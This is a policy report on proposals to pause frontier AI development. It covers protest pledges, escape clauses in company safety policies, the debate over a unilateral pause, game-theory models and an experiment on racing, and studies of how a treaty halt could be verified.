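**War.** A country might bomb a data center because of faulty intelligence, or use the agreement as an excuse to attack a rival. MIRI replies that states already use force against threats like these, and that written rules, public explanations and a list of milder steps would make mistakes less likely. It also argues that a government that wrongly believes superintelligence would benefit it will not stop unless it fears the consequences. Yet MIRI rejected the threat-of-sabotage scenario partly because of its high risk of war, but its own draft relies on the same threat as a last resort. Inspections and the early warning they provide should make force less likely to be needed. Striking a country with nuclear weapons would still be dangerous, so nobody could confidently carry out the draft's final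 penalty against the United States or China.

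## September 2025 to November 2026: promises to pause if the others do

MIRI's draft treaty requires two governments that distrust each other to agree on fifteen articles. A campaign that began two months before MIRI published the draft made a much smaller request, asking the head of each leading AI company to promise publicly to stop if all the others did.

### What the protesters asked for and what they got

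The campaign grew out of hunger strikes. In early September 2025 Guido Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and within days Michael Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop even if its rivals did not, while Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to pledge to stop if others did. According to Stop The AI Race (2026), the protest group Trazzi speaks for, the condition covered every other AI lab in the world, including those in China.

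At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models, so that regulators and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he replied, and described his old hope that the best researchers would take the last steps together in an international laboratory like CERN. He added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West was "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange with a comment by the journalist Robert Wright, who thought Hassabis's answer was easy to give because nobody expected the other companies to be willing.

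Hassabis's answer also fell short of the protesters' request. They wanted him to commit his company to a pause, while Chang asked whether he would advocate one. Google owns DeepMind, so he may not have had the authority to make that commitment alone.

Stop The AI Race treated the answer as a first step and took the same request to three more chief executives. On March 21, 2026, its supporters marched from Anthropic's office to OpenAI's and then to xAI's. They asked Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk to commit publicly to a "conditional global pause", under which each company would stop developing frontier models if every other lab credibly did so, "with independent auditors ensuring compliance". Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported dozens of protesters outside Anthropic, and the organizers' event page later listed 189 attendees. Trazzi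 told Campbell he thought it would be possible to enforce the conditional pause once everyone had agreed to it. Anthropic reversed that order in its June essay, making working verification a condition of any pause.

The group marched again on July 11. According to *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026), it demanded that each chief executive promise to pause "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". Robin Sloan, a novelist who joined the march, wrote that he would have stayed away from a general protest against AI but admired how precise this demand was. His version of the demand leaves out the auditors and does not define which labs are "major".

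Later in 2026, after Amodei and Altman had both called for government action to pace AI, the campaign turned to local government. In *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, Trazzi announced a march to ask San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause on frontier development in the city. This demand no longer depended on other developers pausing too, so if the city had agreed, companies there would have had to stop while others continued. They could also have moved the work elsewhere.

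### Amodei's objection

Amodei and Hassabis shared a stage at Davos that January. In the transcript published in *Letters #314/315* (Gee, 2026), Hassabis suggested that a slightly slower pace might be good but would require coordination. Amodei agreed that he would like more time, and wished the world had five to ten years. He did not think this was possible, because America's adversaries were building the same technology at a similar speed and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" in which both sides slowed down. His main recommendation was to stop selling AI chips to China.

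Stop The AI Race gave two accounts of another remark Amodei made in that session. According to its page for the March protest, he said he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible. On its page for the second march, the group reported only that he said the two of them would "figure something out" if nobody else were in the race. The second version is much weaker, and neither includes a promise to stop if China does.

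In an essay that month on the risks of AI, Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". His argument had three parts:

- The recipe for powerful AI is simple, so many groups can follow it.
- The technology is worth so much, in money and in military strength, that no government would willingly give it up.
- Nobody has a way to enforce an agreement. If companies in the democracies stopped, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going".

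This is a strong objection to a pause by American companies alone, but it doesn't apply to the pledge the protesters wanted, which would take effect only if the Chinese labs stopped as well. If Amodei was right that they never would, signing would never have obliged him to pause. A chief executive might still refuse because signing could bring pressure to pause on weak evidence, or because he doesn't want a pause even if everyone joins. By November Amodei was calling a pause undesirable as well as infeasible.

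Some readers of the essay noticed that Amodei was skeptical of confident predictions that AI would turn on its makers, yet was just as confident in his own prediction about diplomacy. Nobody had seriously tried to negotiate a slowdown with China, so he had little evidence of how China would respond. One reader argued that even a partial agreement could help a lot. Suppose dangerous AI is five years away, the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms add a further threefold gain each year. If governments froze the computing power and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, dangerous AI would be about twelve years away instead. AI that speeds up research on algorithms would shorten that time.

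### Clauses that work the other way

Companies had already added clauses to their safety policies with the opposite effect of a promise to pause, letting a company relax its own safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without them.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, and after consulting governments. One example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe looked imminent, when Anthropic's AI could help prevent it. The October 2024 version required only that another frontier developer had passed, or would soon pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, on the grounds that it would add little to the danger. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including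 the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was vaguer. The company reasoned that some protections do little good unless everyone adopts them, so its use of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar rules.

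In February 2026 Anthropic made its main rule depend on its rivals, which had previously been covered only in the exceptions. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic would delay a model if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If they believed it was in second place, it could continue despite the same evidence of danger.

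An escape clause like OpenAI's and a conditional pledge can lead to the same behavior, since in both cases a company is careful when its rivals are careful and races when they race. They differ when nobody is sure what the rivals are doing. A company with a conditional pledge keeps developing until it has evidence that the others have stopped, while a company with an escape clause keeps its safeguards until it has evidence that a rival has dropped them. The older policies were therefore safer under uncertainty than the pledge the protesters wanted.

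Their weakness is how they reason about small additions to the danger. Suppose five companies each release a model with an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Each can truthfully call its own addition small, but the combined risk is nearly 10 percent. If every company measures itself against its least careful rival, one reckless developer can lower the standard for all. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than such a rival limits how far its own standard would fall, but only relative to a company it does not control.

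### A pledge for researchers

Under a proposal that circulated in May 2026, individual researchers, rather than chief executives, would each pledge to stop work on making AI models more capable for at least K months, but only if N people at every frontier company had pledged the same. The author left both numbers open. The project would start with a survey of researchers on what conditions would persuade them to sign. The author was looking for feedback and did not expect to run the project.

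A signer could take a vacation, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research. The author took the idea partly from biologists who had agreed to stop work toward "mirror life", bacteria built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognize. Those biologists were giving up research that they had started themselves and that was years from producing anything, whereas AI researchers would be stopping work on their employers' main product.

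The proposed list had seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If N were 100, and 300 people signed at each of the first six but only 99 at DeepSeek, nobody would walk out. This rule protects signers from sacrificing their jobs for nothing, but it lets the least willing workforce block the walkout. A fixed number also doesn't account for who the signers are. MIRI estimated that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development, so losing 50 of them could disrupt it more than losing 500 others.

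The practical problems are worse:

- **Anonymity.** A website would publish the running totals under labels such as "Org. A", so that managers could not see which company was close to a walkout. It would still have to check that each signer worked where they claimed. A work email address is the obvious proof, but an employer can read its own email system, and the author knew of no risk-free method. Once the walkout began, the signers' absence would give them away in any case.
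- **Retaliation.** Signers could lose their jobs, and some could not afford months without pay. American labor law protects strikes over pay and working conditions. It is much less clear that it protects a walkout over what the company is building.
- **Visas.** About two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States had been educated in other countries. Those on H-1B work visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find a new sponsor, which is less time than a walkout of several months would last.
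- **China.** Researchers at Alibaba and DeepSeek could face government scrutiny as well as dismissal, and they have few examples of collective action to follow. Leaving them out would make the trigger easier to reach, but some American researchers might then refuse to sign.

One reader questioned how much a walkout would slow AI progress, arguing that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. That was more plausible in 2026 than three years earlier, since AI was writing most of the code at some companies, and the author agreed that the researchers' chance to make a difference might be closing. The same reader looked at an index of model capabilities on which the leading model scored 160 and Meta's best scored 155. The leaders were gaining about 13.6 points a year, so Meta was four to five months behind. If only the most safety-minded researchers stopped for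 a year, Meta and others would pass their companies well before the year ended.

The author argued that even a failed pledge would be useful, because it would show that the industry's staff could not restrain it and that governments had to. But a low total would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that researchers feared their employers or that they didn't think the danger justified a walkout.

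### The argument over stopping first

The blogger Scott Alexander had written sympathetically about pauses in which both sides stop. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue on his blog Astral Codex Ten, an opponent keeps protesting that China would race ahead, however often the supporter explains that China would pause too. In the autumn of 2026, Alexander attacked people who wanted one side to stop alone in an essay called "Against SURA".

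SURA is Scott Alexander's abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his three-part definition: companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if their rivals carry on; their employees, including safety staff, should resign; and a country that takes the danger seriously should restrict AI even if others race.

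Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He doubts that it will happen, and he thinks much of humanity's chance of a good outcome lies in the fallback, Plan C. As Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes that plan, the safety-minded companies first build as large a lead as they can. Just before AI becomes truly dangerous, they agree on a pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up. If the careful companies stop now, or their careful employees leave, there will be no lead to spend. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, supports Alexander on this point. Safety measures cost money and time, he argues, and only a company that is ahead can afford them. (Mechanize, a company that hires software engineers, sponsored the post. Decker wrote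 that his views were independent of it.)

Plan C's value depends on the size of the lead. If the less careful companies are four or five months behind, as the estimate above suggests for Meta, the safety work has to fit into that time, but Lifland expects it to take many years. The lead could grow if AI speeds up the leaders' own research. But racing brings the dangerous moment closer for everyone, and Mowshowitz lists this lost time among the main arguments for stopping early. He agrees with Alexander that a global pause may well fail and that somebody should prepare for that, but he thinks moderate calls to stop would probably help even Plan C.

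Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that every company can justify racing on the grounds that it trusts itself more than its rivals, and that if they all do, the result is the race that Plan C's supporters say they fear. Alexander replied that he would most like a global pause and, failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that those companies might fail to arrange one, but in that case he saw no reason to press the better side to surrender. He would not ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs, or ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army.

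*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes that reply and offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace thinks the government should arrest both groups. Ukraine's army protects Ukrainians, and a country's nuclear weapons may deter an attack. Alexander's comparisons to them are apt if a careful company's superintelligence would protect people from a careless company's, but Pace's are closer if any company's superintelligence would probably escape control, in which case a lead is worth very little.

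Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander chose the weakest version of his opponents' plan. Geoffrey Irving has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute. In Irving's version, a company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on new capabilities too. It moves the staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. It then offers to adapt that definition as others join, and resumes the paused work if nobody does.

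The payoff table from the start of this report gives a rough idea of when that is worth trying, if its scores are treated as monthly. A company that stops alone for a month gets 0 instead of 1, so it loses 1. If its rival then joins for six months, the company gets 3 a month instead of 1, a gain of 12. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance that the rival joins is better than one in twelve. But stopping alone for a month may do lasting damage, because customers and researchers leave. If the total loss is 6, the chance has to be better than one in two. Irving's proposal is therefore most attractive to a company that can pause briefly without losing its position, which is easier if its staff keep working on products. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 showed that a leading company can stop for a while and recover, but not whether rivals would follow, because OpenAI had not invited any to join.

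Irving also argues that companies are no more willing to promise to pause if others do than to pause alone, even though the conditional promise seems easier to make. Irving's reason is that a conditional pledge obliges a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do. If a competitor announces a pause but its data centers still draw full power, it could be serving customers or training in secret. A company with a conditional pledge would have to decide whether to halt its most valuable work without knowing which, while a company that pauses on its own terms needs to know only what its own teams are doing.

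That is true at the start of the pause, but before deciding whether to resume, Irving's company has to judge from the same ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have joined. Its advantage is that it can choose in advance how long to wait.

### What a pledge would have to specify

If every chief executive had made the promise that Stop The AI Race wanted, exactly as worded, each company would have had to stop only once all the others had stopped. They could all have continued the race indefinitely without breaking the promise. The promise needs a trigger that does not depend on another company stopping first, such as a fixed number of days after the last company signs.

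The table compares the marchers' wording with an invented version that an outsider could check.

| What the pledge must specify | The marchers' demand | A version someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to stop | Every other "major" lab | A list of companies, plus any other that trains a model above a stated number of FLOP |
| What they stop | Developing frontier models | Training runs above that number, further training of existing models, and listed kinds of research |
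| When the pause begins | Once the others have stopped | At noon, 30 days after the last signature |
| What counts as proof | Each lab stops "credibly"; the March version added auditors | A named auditor inspects every company and reports by a fixed date |
| What happens if one company resumes | Not stated | The auditor warns the others, who may resume if it has not stopped again within 14 days |
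| When the pause ends | Not stated | After six months, unless the companies renew it |
| Who is bound | The chief executive | The company, through a vote of its board |

The first row is the hardest to get right. A short list of companies is easier to complete but leaves out some that could catch up during the pause. If the list is long, any one firm can prevent the pause by refusing to sign, and some firms would need their government's permission. The second row has to cover AI systems that do research inside a company. Otherwise, a lab could stop training but keep using its existing models to design the next one.

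The version in the right-hand column is also the most exposed to the antitrust problem that Alaga and Schuett raised in 2023, because it has a shared start date and auditor and an agreed list of banned research.

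## 2026: what game theory and an experiment say about rivals stopping together

The prisoner's dilemma between companies A and B used invented scores. With different scores, two rivals can each have a selfish reason to stop. In 2026 several researchers published models that derive the scores from assumptions about danger, profit and detection, and one team reported the results of a game in which it paid people to race each other. The researchers all use their models to find stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is that both sides continue.

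### When pausing is in a country's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim, often made by opponents of a ban on superintelligence, that each country does better by racing whatever the others do. One co-author is Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. The paper's model has two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each decides once whether to race or pause. If a racing country wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which is a catastrophe for both. A pausing country takes no such risk but is less likely to win.

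Four quantities determine what happens:

- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead, which gives it better odds when both countries make the same choice.
- The winner's advantage, W, ranges from 0 to 1. Winning safely scores 1 and losing safely scores 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good it is to win. In a catastrophe both countries score −C.
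- Technological uncertainty is supposed to represent doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas somebody always wins, so it works more like luck. The more of it there is, the less a head start or extra speed matters.

In one case, two countries are evenly matched, W = 1, and uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels that Roussel and colleagues plot. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. A country that races while the other pauses wins 82 percent of the time, and then keeps control with probability 0.85, so its average score is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). If C is above about 1.6, that score is less than 0.5 and neither country wants to break a joint pause. If C is above about 8.9, each prefers to pause even when the other races.

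Between those two figures, the outcome is stable whether both countries race or both pause. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust", because each country will pause if it is confident that the other will. A large capability gap can instead produce "Subversion", in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. If the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time when both countries make the same choice, this happens for values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6. The frontrunner doesn't need to take risks because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard has little to lose by racing.

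An online essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gets a similar pattern from simpler arithmetic. Both countries receive a payoff of 0 if neither builds superintelligence. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a country that builds it alone has an expected payoff below 0 once the chance of disaster exceeds 10 percent. The harm of losing to a rival doesn't affect this calculation, because the rival has stopped. But it makes stopping frightening for a country that can't tell whether its rival has stopped too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other's help.

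Countries could make a joint pause easier by agreeing to share the benefits of AI, as ControlAI intended with its joint laboratory. In the evenly matched example, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 cuts the required C from 1.6 to about 0.8.

The model's most important assumption is that pausing removes all the risk while leaving a country able to win. When both countries pause, one of them still ends up with safe superintelligence, so they give up very little by pausing. A country that signed MIRI's treaty could not count on that outcome. The assumption of a 15 percent risk is almost as important. A government that put the risk at 1 percent and expected the same advantage from racing would keep to a joint pause only if C were at least about 38.

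Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing opinion polls, safety summits and President Biden's 2023 executive order. But President Trump had already cancelled that order, and polls of the public do not measure what a government believes.

### An experiment with 340 people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had each participant run an imaginary company and race against one other person for a small cash bonus. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, and 340 finished. About 44 percent were from South Africa.

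In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player one step forward, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and earned them more. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, or the players split the points if they tied.

A player who won or tied could also suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the game. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, it was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

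Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent risk group and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted safer play at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. A separate test of participants' taste for gambling did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and far more of its members were South African, so the lower risk may not explain its higher rate of Unsafe choices. Once the researchers controlled for such differences, the gap between this group and the others was no longer statistically significant.

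The researchers then searched the data for other patterns. The odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This tentatively suggests that one reckless company can make others reckless, but the main estimate of the effect was not quite statistically significant in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for differences between pairs. The evidence for the paper's title is weaker still. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe significantly less often in only one of the four main regressions that included race position, and then only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe.

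### When is mutual safety stable?

In this worked example of the same game, each player has only two strategies, always Safe and always Unsafe. A game lasts nine rounds on average, and *r* is the maximum risk. The table shows one player's average total.

| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player always Safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Player always Unsafe** | 121.6 × (1 − *r*) | 68 × (1 − *r*) |

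Two Safe players tie and split the prize. Each also earns 1 point a round, for a total of 50 + 9 = 59. A Safe player facing an Unsafe one loses the race and earns 0.6 a round, for a total of 5.4. The Unsafe player gets the whole prize and 2.4 a round, for a total of 121.6, but keeps it only if there is no setback. Two Unsafe players get 50 + 18 = 68 each, subject to the same risk.

Mutual safety is stable if a player cannot gain by switching to Unsafe. This requires 59 to be at least 121.6 × (1 − *r*), so *r* must be at least 1 − 59/121.6, or about 0.515. Mutual Unsafe play is stable if a player cannot gain by switching to Safe. This requires 68 × (1 − *r*) to be at least 5.4, so *r* must be at most 1 − 5.4/68, or about 0.921.

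| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | Both Unsafe |
| 30% | 59 | 85.1 | 5.4 | 47.6 | Both Unsafe |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | Either |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | Either |
| 95% | 59 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 3.4 | Both Safe |

As the danger rises, cooperation becomes possible long before playing Unsafe becomes irrational. At 30 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because both players would be better off if both played Safe, but each gains by switching to Unsafe. At 90 percent, two Unsafe players earn 6.8 each, compared with 59 each if both played Safe, but a player who switched to Safe alone would get only 5.4.

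This result no longer holds when a player can use a third strategy, which is to choose Unsafe once and then copy the rival's previous move. Against a rival who always plays Safe, this player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with only one Unsafe round. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that earns about 99 on average, compared with 59 for staying Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore find that always playing Safe, regardless of what rivals do, is never stable. At that risk level, the only stable strategy of the four they compare is to start Safe and then copy the rival, which resembles a conditional pledge.

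This finding depends on who bears the risk. In the experiment, only a winner could suffer a setback, so someone who fell slightly behind a reckless rival was protected. But if a company lost control of a superintelligence, its rivals would suffer too.

### Could two companies slow down without a government?

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by economists at MIT and Columbia, models two firms that care only about profit and face a shared risk of disaster. At every moment, each firm chooses its speed of development, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. AI is harmless up to the level that safety research has reached. Beyond that level, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits could happen at any time, and the risk may grow as the leading firm moves further ahead of safety research. A firm's profit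 rises with its own capability and falls, by a smaller amount, with its rival's.

Their "pacing profile" is a complete plan for how both firms behave:

- If the firms are level with each other and below the safe limit, they race up to it.
- At the limit, they advance together at the speed of safety research.
- If they are level but above the limit, they pause until safety research catches up. If it is so far behind that waiting would cost too much, they race.
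- If one firm is behind, it races to catch up. This adds no danger, because the risk depends only on the leading firm. The leader waits, or races for a while and then waits, or never waits, whichever is most profitable.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, safety research moves at half of full speed. A firm that races while its rival keeps pacing raises its profit growth by 1 per period. If both race, each gains only 0.5, because the rival's progress reduces the benefit. Firms weigh these gains against the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh express as an equivalent steady rate of disaster per period.

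If that rate is below 0.5, the firms race, because even a mutual race is worth more to them than pacing. If it is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable. Both firms then prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. If the rate is above 1, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even when its rival never does, so endless racing is no longer stable, though the pacing plan still is.

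These cutoffs are high by ordinary safety standards. Suppose racing would make both companies' profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster than pacing would. Pacing could last only if racing carried roughly a 10 percent annual risk of disaster. The firms in the model count a disaster only as lost profit, so companies that also cared about the rest of humanity would slow down sooner. But a government that wanted companies to slow down at a 1 percent annual risk could not rely on their self-interest.

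Secrecy makes pacing harder because AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a firm could race for months before its rival noticed. If safety research moves at half speed and a model stays hidden for six months, the racing firm gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. In the middle range of danger, firms keep pacing only if racing is detected soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with roughly an employee's access, who would reveal progress before a model's release.

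The model relies on a safe limit that both firms can see and that advances at a speed they cannot change. In reality, nobody knows exactly how capable an AI system can safely be, and companies do much of the safety research themselves. Two firms that meant to stay within the limit could disagree about where it was, and each might then think the other was cheating.

### Why an agreement may run out of time

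Detection is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan considers two countries that stop improving their AI but continue safety research. They also keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months.

At the start of the pause, the follower is six months behind. If it secretly resumed development, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as it gets closer. A year into the pause, the follower has four times as much computing power and could catch up in 8.6 months. After two years it would need only 5.7 months. The leader would then have less than half the original time to respond, even though the gap between the two countries' AI has not changed.

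Gan puts this shrinking window into a prisoner's dilemma. The leader's score comes first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

If monitors discover a secret advance in time, the other country restarts and both score 1. Otherwise the cheater scores 3.2. By the same arithmetic as for companies A and B, cheating no longer raises a country's expected score once the chance of discovery reaches about 32 percent.

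Monitoring has to be more intensive to reach a 32 percent chance of detection in a shorter time. Let *m* be the average number of discoveries a month that monitors would make if someone were cheating. The chance of at least one discovery in *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32 percent when *m* × *w* is about 0.383. Monitoring subtracts 27 × *m* from each country's payoff. Before that subtraction, each country gets 2.5 for cooperating and 1 for racing, so cooperation is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating subtracts no more than 1.5.

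| Months into the pause | Follower's time to catch up (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying, if the gain is 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the window is 6.9 months long. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but each would rather race than bear that cost. The AI Futures Project's Plan A calls for a five-year pause.

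The date depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last through month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, cooperation could not begin. With a two-month delay in restarting development, the date would be month 10.9. If the countries also agreed to do equal amounts of safety research and checked that they had, it would be month 25.5. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost. Freezing the supply of chips, as some of MIRI's researchers have proposed, would stop the window from shrinking.

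A 32 percent chance of discovery is also a low standard for a treaty about catastrophe. It would deter a calculating government, but about two thirds of attempts to cheat would still go undetected. Catching 90 percent of them would require six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, which would cost more than three times what each country gains from the agreement.

Deterrence also depends on a believable threat to restart. *Agreements Have a Clock* bases its risks of catastrophe partly on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which a full-speed race would probably end in disaster. If governments expected risks that high, a leader that discovered cheating would at first prefer to keep waiting because restarting would be too dangerous, and the follower, knowing this, could cheat without fear of a restart. At that level of risk, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1, when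 safety research has made a race less deadly, until month 10.4.

In the example, being overtaken even briefly counts as a decisive defeat. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause overtakes the leader, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the most advanced level first. If only that final level matters, the follower gains little by cheating, and the countries have more time than the example suggests.

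### What the models imply for a real pause

In all of these models, a joint pause requires both sides to fear AI, but over a wide range of conditions that fear is not enough. Both sides can prefer a joint pause and still race because each expects the other to race. A treaty or pledge can help by setting a common date to stop and a way to confirm that both sides have stopped.

The common date matters because each side would prefer to stop second. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines firms that cannot restart once they stop and may suspect that their rival will never stop. If news of a stop travels slowly, or trust is low, the firms may race until disaster strikes. Faster news usually helps, but at intermediate levels of trust it can do harm at first, because waiting for proof that the rival has stopped becomes more attractive than stopping first. Partial transparency could therefore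 lead two companies to keep racing while each waits for the other to stop.

Economists disagree about whether one company can start a slowdown by itself. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader that slows down while a rival is determined to race, and then resumes, ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had kept racing. The small loss favors Irving's suggestion of a brief pause to invite others. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* in which, when one company credibly promises to slow down, its rivals slow down too. In that model, dividing the same resources among more firms increases both speed and danger. A pause will probably be harder to arrange as more companies reach the frontier.

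These results don't show which of these games OpenAI and Anthropic, or Washington and Beijing, are playing. That depends on how dangerous their leaders think AI is and how much they expect to gain by winning, and nobody has measured either. Roussel and colleagues chose their 15 percent from surveys of researchers, and Gan describes the national payoffs as illustrative. The models also treat a country or company as a single calculating player. A president facing an election may care more about the next two years than about the risk of extinction, and a chief executive who wants to pause may have to persuade investors and comply with antitrust law.

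The people in the experiment played for a few pounds and could not negotiate or sign an agreement, so its results are weak evidence of what a government would do after two years of talks and inspections. The models are more useful for identifying what negotiators need to find out, such as how quickly each side could catch up in secret. They also assume that inspectors can detect a secret advance at some price, but whether inspectors can do so is a technical question that cannot be settled with game theory.

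## Mid-2026: whether a halt could be verified, enforced and ended

Between June and August 2026, researchers published four studies of what governments would need in order to catch cheating, keep a halt in force and eventually end it. All four take MIRI's November 2025 draft treaty as their model, and MIRI staff wrote two of them.

### Where the draft treaty would fail first

The broadest of the four comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, the Dutch nonprofit behind the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reason that if a group of chips is powerful enough to break an agreement, somebody has to supervise it. This gives governments three jobs:

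- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition.** Every new AI chip has to go from the factory to a monitored site.
- **Detecting capacity outside control.** Inspectors have to find existing chips that their owners did not declare.
- **Preventing escape from control.** Chips at monitored sites must do only permitted work.

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals, including MIRI's, ControlAI's and Aguirre's. They listed 15 types of policy for preventing escape, 11 for preventing acquisition and 8 for detecting hidden chips, none of which appear in Aguirre's plan. They then asked whether governments could still do each job as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls.

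Under MIRI's draft, governments could probably keep control of new chips, because few companies can make them. Besides TSMC and ASML, the industry depends on three makers of high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. If tracking failed, governments could stop production altogether.

Monitored sites also look manageable, because inspectors who had doubts about what a site was doing could cut power to the whole building. People would lose the AI services the site provided, but this would work at small sites as well as large ones.

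The draft would fail first at finding hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but it has identified the buildings for only about 15 percent of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Satellites help mainly with large sites. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building that size. At 1,000 chips, the equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. In one test, a program for spotting data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one.

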